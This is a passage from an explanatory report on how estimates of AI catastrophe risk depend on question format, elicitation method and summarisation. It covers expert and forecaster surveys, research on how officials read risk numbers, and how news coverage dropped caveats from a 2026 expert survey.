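These findings support reporting measured AI failure rates with ranges, since those rates resemble the statistics in the experiments. They give weaker support for ranges around the probability of an AI catastrophe. Those ranges can span a factor of 100 or more and reflect disagreement between experts as well as gaps in the data. Readers might reasonably decide that they can learn almost nothing from such a range.

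### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A forecaster may say 50% about a fair coin or about a question they know nothing about. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes separating the two cases. The brief comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but you have not seen the other three. How likely is the die to land on a star?

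| Measure | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One face in six definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| Probability | One of the three faces you have seen has a star | 1/3 |
| Plausibility | Four faces in six could have a star | 4/6 |

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. If you saw every face of the die, all three measures would give the same number.

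The probability of 1/3 depends on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden face had a 50% chance of a star would expect 1.5 more stars and get a probability of 2.5/6, or about 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't require either assumption.

For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts to divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The measures are then:

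- **Belief = C**
- **Plausibility = C + I**
- **Probability = C / (C + N)**

Two experts can give the same 25% probability for very different reasons. One might answer 25% for C, 75% for N and nothing for ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other, with almost no evidence either way, might answer 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, so Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker might want strong safeguards in the first case and more research in the second, but couldn't tell the two cases apart from the 25% alone.

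The measures could also show what experts disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and a skeptical group put it at 0.1%. Both could have the same Belief of 0.05%, if the skeptics saw strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group saw hardly any. The groups would then agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so this is only a possibility.

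Combining experts' opinions is harder because the result depends on the rule used. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe, and the rest to no catastrophe. Multiplying their probabilities gives 3% agreement on catastrophe, 68% agreement on no catastrophe and 29% conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so both measures become 3/71, or about 4%.

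An analyst's interpretation of the experts' answers can change the result even more. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance rather than confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief rises to 32% and the Plausibility to 100%. Lohn acknowledges that different methods can give strange and varied results. Experts also have less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and their answers would still be judgments.

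Lohn argues that the main benefit is clearer communication, but the brief includes no test on readers. Lohn had also not yet seen anyone apply the measures to AI risk. Part of their appeal is that "belief" and "plausibility" are familiar words, but readers often misinterpret "likely" and "unlikely", which are also familiar. Someone who reads that a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 99.7% could easily think it is almost certain, when the figure means only that there is almost no evidence against it.

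Researchers could test whether readers shown the two kinds of 25% forecast can tell which expert knows more. Until someone runs that experiment, the safer part of Lohn's proposal is to keep asking experts for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. An author can report those answers in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to learn new measures.

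## How the form of the question changes estimates of AI catastrophe

The formats described so far change how people read an existing number. The format of a question can also change the number itself, because estimates of AI catastrophe are judgments that people give in percentages, on a slider or in some other form. Elicitation means asking people to state a probability. Most of the surveys below are about AI. The experiments on lists of causes, medical estimates and weather forecasts are not, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

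### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

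For comparison, the institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates, who also answered in percentages. It then surveyed the same sample again, this time asking people to fill in the X in "1 in X" and giving them ten examples of known chances. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The table shows the median answers.

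| Who answered | Format | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (AI experts in the last column) | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, after ten examples | 1 in X | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, the first estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and the second implies about 270.

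The one-in-X format may not explain the whole drop, because the graduates were given examples at the same time. They were also answering for a second time, and being asked again may have made some of them think their first answer was wrong.

The examples clearly affected people's estimates. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a further survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people gave extinction from AI the lowest chance still on the list. They may have had no idea how to judge such a risk, or they may have chosen the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely".

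The format could also have contributed to the drop. Writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage takes six zeros (0.0000033%), so someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible may just write 1%. People also tend to see a one-in-X chance as larger than the same risk in another format, so they may need a bigger X to express the same low level of worry. But that effect is modest in experiments and could explain only a tiny part of the 600,000-fold drop.

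A reader of the institute's announcement proposed a test to distinguish the two explanations. One group would see very rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, while another would see one-in-X chances no rarer than 1 in 100. If estimates fell sharply in the first group but not in the second, the examples would be the cause.

The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Examples can move an estimate toward the truth or away from it, and nobody can check which happened with an estimate of extinction risk. Karger tried the method on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, using a risk whose value is known. Rodriguez first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. The example improved her estimate, but this was one person answering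 one question.

Going by the graduates' median answers, AI's share of the total risk changed little, from two fifths in the first survey to half in the second. People who can't say whether a risk is 2% or one in millions may still have a fairly stable view of how it compares with other risks.

### Would experts' estimates fall too?

After the results came out, one critic asked whether experts' high estimates were also an artifact of asking for percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The critic agreed that it was probably smaller, but noted that an effect much smaller than a six-order-of-magnitude drop could still be large.

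The critic is right that a much smaller effect would still matter. If one-in-X questions lowered the AI experts' median only tenfold, it would fall from 3% to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried one-in-X questions on either group.

Clever, well-informed people can still lack a feel for small probabilities. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

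Researchers have started looking for better ways to ask about small probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to consider them. The post proposes asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say), then narrowing it down.

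Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, is leading a large experiment on such methods. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about low probabilities produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that these results might not hold up. Because the experiment uses questions with known answers, it can show which method works best for risks like lightning, but researchers will still have to assume that the same is true for AI catastrophe.

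### Boxes, sliders and buttons

How people enter a percentage can change their answer. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others clicked a button for a range, such as 5–25%. The average answer was 24% and the median 11%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates.

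AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, the buttons had much the same effect as the institute's examples of rare events, even though everyone answered in percentages. AI Impacts describes the informal poll as "small and scrappy", so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Participants also read an argument about AI risk and then gave a second estimate. The argument that experts are worried was the least successful at raising estimates. It included experts' 5% estimate of the chance of extinction, and a reader of the post suggested that participants had moved toward that figure. This is plausible, since more than half of them had started above 5%.

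Scales can distort experts' judgments as well. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who had to mark probabilities about cancer patients on a line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and were uncomfortable with so little guidance. When they marked several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. On a line like that, 3%, 0.3% and 1 in 30 million would fall in practically the same place.

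### Which catastrophe, and by when?

The wording of the event can matter as much as the scale. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked each AI researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows the medians reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Median |
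|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The more specific scenario may have been easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median, either because researchers expect any catastrophe to come within a century or because they paid little attention to the time limit.

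Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone also depend on how the question is asked. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some researchers gave the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. Others gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 25 or 50 years. Someone who answers "2060" for a 50% chance should also answer "50%" when asked about 2060, but the two kinds of question produced different forecasts for every milestone in the survey. The paper's combined forecast averages the two, which is a reasonable compromise but hides the disagreement from anyone who reads only that forecast.

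The time window can even determine whether two groups seem to disagree. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together the worried and skeptical groups, 22 people in all, whose estimates of 25% and 0.1% Lohn cites. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that those estimates were for a catastrophe by 2100. For the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction and the loss of at least half the population with a large drop in wellbeing. Much of the original 250-fold disagreement seems to have been about timing, though the longer question may also have covered more outcomes.

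Forecasters may not notice how strict some definitions are. The 2022 tournament counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000. A reader of Morris's post calculated that this requires 99.99994% of people to die, and guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. If so, their answers overstate the risk of extinction as the tournament defined it.

### A survey error, and the latest expert forecasts

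Even professional forecasters can misinterpret a question. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its reports stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. But LEAP had asked experts to predict what percentage of its panelists would choose that scenario in 2030.

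An expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress can be very different from their estimate of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid." Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening, and expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%.

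The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake. It had a good reason for the odd wording, since it can check in 2030 how many panelists choose each scenario, whereas people might never agree on whether progress was "rapid". But the LEAP question was three and a half pages long, and at least one panelist admitted misreading it, so nobody knows how many people answered it as intended.

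Another criticism was that panelists had to choose the closest of three scenarios even if they expected less progress than the "slow" one, which included robots loading dishwashers in some homes. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and that question was about AI progress, not catastrophe.

The panel's most recent risk forecasts come from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts estimated its probability under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

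| Deadline | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

None of these is the experts' overall probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would combine the bottom row as 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. A headline saying "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would omit that the 10% applies only if the rapid scenario happens.

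The institute summarizes the table as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The table also does not prove that slowing AI down would cut the risk by the same factor, because a world with slow progress could differ in other ways, such as having stricter regulation.

Forecasters give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. A catastrophe under the 10% definition would kill around 800 million people, so a news story that calls both events "AI disasters" would combine forecasts about very different levels of harm.

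### Why listing the causes can make a risk seem smaller

An author may explain a forecast by dividing it among several causes, such as cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and loss of control. In 2023, Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported 13 experiments in which dividing a risk among its causes made it seem less likely. They called this the unlikelihood effect.

In one experiment, some participants read that 58% of people would get an infection from one species of flea. Others read that the total was 58% and that seven species each accounted for between 7% and 10%. The total chance was the same, but participants who saw the list rated infection as less likely on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". Karmarkar and Kupor thought that a series of small numbers leads readers to see the outcome as unlikely.

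Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the data and found that most people had not shifted at all. A minority gave extremely low answers, which lowered the average. Some of them had probably averaged the percentages instead of adding them, which turns 58% into about 8%. Others may have missed the total, and in five of the original experiments, people who saw a list were not told the total.

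In their own experiments, Ingendahl and colleagues found that the flea effect was large at first (0.70 standard deviations) but shrank to 0.23 when they added a pie chart. It disappeared when people first solved a similar problem about car ownership, in which they had to add up the shares of several brands.

These remedies worked less well in two other scenarios. In one about vitamin deficiency, the researchers split a 96% risk among 21 proteins without giving the total, and a strong effect remained even with a pie chart. In one about pollen, the addition problem only roughly halved the effect. Misunderstanding therefore explains much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

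All of these scenarios were about health. If the effect carries over to AI, a report that lists ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe at 1% each will leave some readers thinking the total risk is 1%, when it is 10%. Such a report should give the total in the same sentence as the list.

Lists can also raise estimates. Ingendahl and colleagues note that, according to a well-known theory of judgment, people usually find an outcome more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. That theory fits the answers of the researchers who gave loss of control a higher probability than AI advances in general. Lists may raise estimates in some cases and lower them in others because a vivid cause without a number reminds readers of something they had overlooked, while a cause labeled "1%" gives them a small number to focus on.

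### Does "3 in 100" mean anything for an event that can happen only once?

The phrase "3 in 100 patients" describes people a doctor could count. There is only one humanity, so a "3 in 100" chance that AI will destroy it needs another interpretation.

Forecasters who give an AI catastrophe a 3% chance may mean that they consider it as likely as drawing one of the 3 marked tickets in a lottery of 100. The 3% could also be a claim about all their forecasts together. If they are well calibrated, about 3 in 100 of the events to which they assign 3% will happen, even if each event is unique. In that case, the 100 are different predictions by the same person, most of them unrelated to AI.

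Researchers can test the claim about calibration when outcomes are known soon. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes tournaments in which thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. That inauguration happened only once, but forecasts of it could still be right or wrong. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, cites the same tournaments to argue that asking experts for numbers adds useful information even about rare events.

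Asking for counts makes more sense for some judgments than for others. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* asked cancer specialists to imagine 100 patients with a given tumor and estimate how many would have a particular feature. The study also tried lotteries, but the specialists found the situations hard to picture, and the method was far too slow for eliciting thousands of probabilities. Cancer specialists can at least draw on real patients, but an AI expert asked to imagine 100 worlds like ours has no experience of such worlds.

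Weather forecasts are a closer comparison, since they also concern a single event. The 2014 review *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* cites an experiment by Susan Joslyn and Rebecca Nichols in which people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. Readers of the frequency may have wondered what the hundred cases were. This is only one experiment about weather, but it gives some support for writing "a 3% chance, in the forecasters' judgment" rather than "3 in 100" when the subject is extinction.

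### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that unique events can have probabilities. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one unless the forecaster can defend it to a skeptic. They see three possible defenses: past cases, a theory and good judgment. They argue that each fails.

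Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash because they have records of millions of similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, has defended using loose comparisons for events that seem unprecedented, such as a country leaving the euro. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that events differ only by degree in how closely they resemble past ones, but think extinction from AI has much weaker precedents than a euro exit.

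For some disasters, theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to large ones and use physics to estimate the damage. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody can model this way.

Estimates of AI catastrophe therefore rest on judgment, and people's judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects public estimates that range from 0% to almost 100%. Averaging doesn't necessarily help, because the forecasters may share the same biases. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, also finds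 that some of experts' past errors were so extreme that an average may never stabilize as more forecasts are added.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate didn't bring AI experts and superforecasters into agreement. During the tournament, the experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. How much the gap narrowed depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. It halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times as high, compared with 12 times at the start.

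Track records do not yet show whether experts or superforecasters are more believable. On the tournament's 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, questions that resolve by 2030 may show whether people who forecast well over several years also have distinctive views on long-run risk.

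Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long track record would reveal little about a forecaster's accuracy on very small probabilities. They compare a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true chance of an event, with a cautious one, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The cautious forecaster exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, only about 1 in 100 questions has a true chance below 1%, and each of these worsens the cautious forecaster's score only slightly. They calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a trillion questions with the Brier score, and a hundred million with another common scoring rule.

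This part of their argument is weaker than it looks. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores on ordinary events would be identical and cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. That is a lot of work but not impossible, and Atanasov's experiment is a start. Such a test still wouldn't show that someone who is good at estimating deaths by lightning is also good at estimating extinction by AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious objection.

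Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster faces an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons to guess low but don't examine them, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. That argument is about who should have to justify a policy, so it doesn't show which way the estimates are wrong.

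Forecasters concede much of this. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to producing usable estimates of extinction risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Karger also accepts that an official can't do much with an unexplained number from strangers on the internet.

Karger's main reply is that officials can't avoid forecasting, because deciding whether to hold a hearing on AI extinction means assuming something about how likely it is. A published estimate lets others see and challenge that assumption. The US central bank tracks economists' expectations of inflation for similar reasons. But inflation forecasts can be checked within a year or so, whereas nobody will ever learn whether 3% was a better estimate of extinction than 0.38%.

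Morris and the institute recommend asking instead how likely a catastrophe would be under each of several policies, because officials have to choose between policies. Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still support many of the same measures. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favor policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader objected that such policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

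The graduates' two answers show how much policy can depend on the form of the question. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of AI extinction, and a government will pay $10 million for each expected death it prevents. At 1 in 30 million, the safeguard prevents about 133 expected deaths and is worth up to $1.3 billion. At 2%, it prevents 80 million and is worth up to $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. If the safeguard costs $500 million, it is worth buying on either estimate, so the government doesn't need to know which is right. If it costs $1 trillion, it is worth buying if the government uses the percentage answer, but not if it uses the "1 in X" answer.

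## How risk numbers reach officials, and how officials read them

Most of the experiments so far tested patients, students or members of the public. The officials who decide on AI policy have more training and more at stake, but that may not prevent them from misreading risk numbers, since doctors and dentists also misread relative risks. Officials also tend to see a risk number only after someone else has summarized it. None of the experiments on officials below used AI risks, but an expert survey from 2026 shows what can happen to an AI risk number before it reaches a reader.

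### Numbers and words in a security briefing

Some intelligence officials worry that a precise probability looks more scientific than it is and will encourage leaders to act too soon. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 208 students at the US National War College, most of them military officers. They read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw probabilities as phrases such as "likely", and others saw percentages such as 65%. All of them rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and for waiting until they had more information.

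Another 199 officials, at a second military college, each read only one version of the hostage proposal. The table shows how much support for acting changed when percentages replaced words.

| Group | Same hostage proposal | All proposals |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| Officials at the second college | −0.81 | Not tested |
| 1,458 members of the public | −0.98 | −0.45 |

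Numbers made people more cautious about the hostage rescue by similar amounts in all three groups. At the second college, numbers also raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. Across all the proposals, however, the War College officials' average change was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from one scenario, but it counts against the worry that numbers make them rash.

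The caution may have come from the probabilities themselves. In the hostage proposal, "unlikely" and "35 percent" described the same risk of harming civilians, but Friedman and colleagues cite a review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. By the same review, "likely" and "very likely" suggest about a 59% chance of rescuing the hostages, while the percentages gave 52%. Officials who read the words may have imagined a safer mission. If so, an official might approve an AI system when told that failure is "unlikely", but hesitate if given the number its developer had in mind.

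Officials' own estimates were less accurate when they used percentages instead of phrases. The War College group also judged the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when the researchers assumed different meanings for the phrases, and to 5% when they left out the least accurate quarter of participants.

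Officials tend to be too certain in either format. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. These were quick answers to a survey, and official assessments may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts were underconfident.

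### Ten times the benefit for twice the price

Officials also have to judge whether a policy does enough good to be worth its cost. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) asked 191 US federal employees, mostly in senior grades, for the highest price at which they would fund each of several imaginary programs. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, the effect on them and how long it lasted. Multiplying these gives a program's total impact, which differed by up to a factor of 1,000 between versions of the same program.

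The officials' valuations grew roughly in proportion to impact to the power of 0.33. They valued a program with ten times the impact only about twice as much, and one with a thousand times the impact about ten times as much. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the power was 0.21, so the officials were more sensitive to impact, but their valuations were still far from proportional to it.

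Toma and Bell tested two displays to help officials take impact into account. One showed two versions of a program side by side. The other converted each possible price into an annual cost per person helped, a figure officials could have calculated from the description.

| Display | Power | Increase in value for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One program at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Annual cost per person helped | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
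| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

An official could have good reasons not to value programs in proportion to their impact, such as a limited budget or a benefit from launching any new program. But those reasons don't explain why the display changed the answers. Difficult arithmetic was probably part of the problem. Respondents may also have guessed from the side-by-side display which answer the researchers wanted, because the two versions differed in only one feature.

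An agency could compare AI safeguards by cost per serious failure prevented. A safeguard that costs $1 million and prevents 100 failures costs $10,000 per failure prevented, while one that costs $2 million and prevents 1,000 costs $2,000. Showing the two figures side by side should help officials notice the difference. But the same layout could exaggerate differences in hours per incident, as it did with internet speeds.

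### Percentage changes and local officials

The newest experiment, *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), tested formats directly. In November 2025, 1,713 US city and county employees saw tables describing pairs of imaginary programs for housing, criminal justice or staff wellbeing. Each table covered up to 15 features, including each program's effect, cost and evaluation method. Participants chose which program, if either, to recommend.

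Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. Relative figures like this also made treatments look better to patients and doctors. The format of the cost made little difference.

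The quality of the evidence had much less influence. Testing a program on 5,000 people instead of 20 made officials only 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend it. Using a randomized experiment instead of a focus group made them 2.2 points more likely to, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials also rated the research behind large effects as more reliable, even though the researchers had varied effect size and method independently.

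If officials read AI evaluations in the same way, a large multiple from a tiny test could especially impress them. Anthropic's bioweapons trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, yet a reported "threefold uplift" might influence an official more than a modest result from hundreds of people. A developer could make this less likely by putting both groups' success rates and the number of participants in the same sentence as the multiple.

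### The "18 of 24" figure

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and the researchers averaged their answers.

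With no new AI-specific safeguards from governments or companies, the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or hacking. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale harm to things like privacy or democracy. If a life is worth $10 million, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. An official who imagines a million deaths may therefore imagine something much worse than many of the experts did.

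The definition also helps explain why these estimates are much higher than some others. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier projects gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for events that would kill about 800 million people. The survey's experts might also be more worried than most, since many volunteered and all rated risks in their own specialties.

Another easy mistake is to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, when they overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their results don't imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they never asked experts for that probability.

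### What dropped out along the way

The warning about combining the risks appears in a footnote to the paper but not in its abstract. The press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes both the warning and the definition of "catastrophic" but gives the five-year window only near the end. The project's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the "18 of 24" figure and the time window, and defines "catastrophic" further down. Its takeaways and detailed findings omit the warning.

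The trade news site PPC Land kept the definition and the window but also left out the warning. It described the figures as "calibrated expert beliefs", although the paper warns that they are not calibrated real-world frequencies. It also wrongly named fraud, instead of weapons and cyberattacks, as the experts' most common top concern.

International Business Times misreported a survey's average probability of about 20% as a share of scientists. The headline of its *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continued, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The average would be 20% if every expert answered 20%, or if one in five were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The Forecasting Research Institute made the reverse mistake when it reported a predicted share of panelists as a probability.

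The headline also presented the experts' estimate as the chance that AI would develop dangerous capabilities, when they had estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from those capabilities. The article's short description did give a 20% chance within five years, but it mentioned a million deaths and left out the $100 billion alternative.

| Version | Definition of "catastrophic" | Time window | Warning about combining risks |
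|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, full paper | Complete | Yes | In a footnote |
| Saeri and colleagues, abstract | Deaths and losses as examples | Yes | No |
| MIT Sloan, press release | Deaths, losses and "comparable harms" | Near the end | Yes |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, takeaways and findings | Below the takeaways | Yes | No |
| PPC Land | Deaths, losses and other harms | Yes | No |
| International Business Times, headline and description | Deaths, but not the $100 billion | Yes | No |

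Information was lost before journalists were involved, because the abstract left out the warning. The researchers could have prevented this by adding a sentence such as "These probabilities overlap and cannot be added together." Journalists could still have omitted it, but anyone who quoted the abstract in full would have passed it on.

In the press release, one of the researchers also said that risks of this size would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. But limits in those industries usually apply to one reactor or one hour of flight, while the survey covers the whole world for five years. If every reactor only just met the US limit for core damage, the chance of at least one such accident worldwide would be about 20% over five years. This doesn't make a 10% risk from AI acceptable, because core damage usually does far less harm than a million deaths.

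News reports can also easily drop an estimate's time window. In September 2026, several outlets reported an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included "in the next 10 years", but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave no period. A reader who took the 10% to mean by 2100 would think the yearly risk was only about a seventh as large, and see the danger as far less urgent.

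### Officials, legislators and their staff

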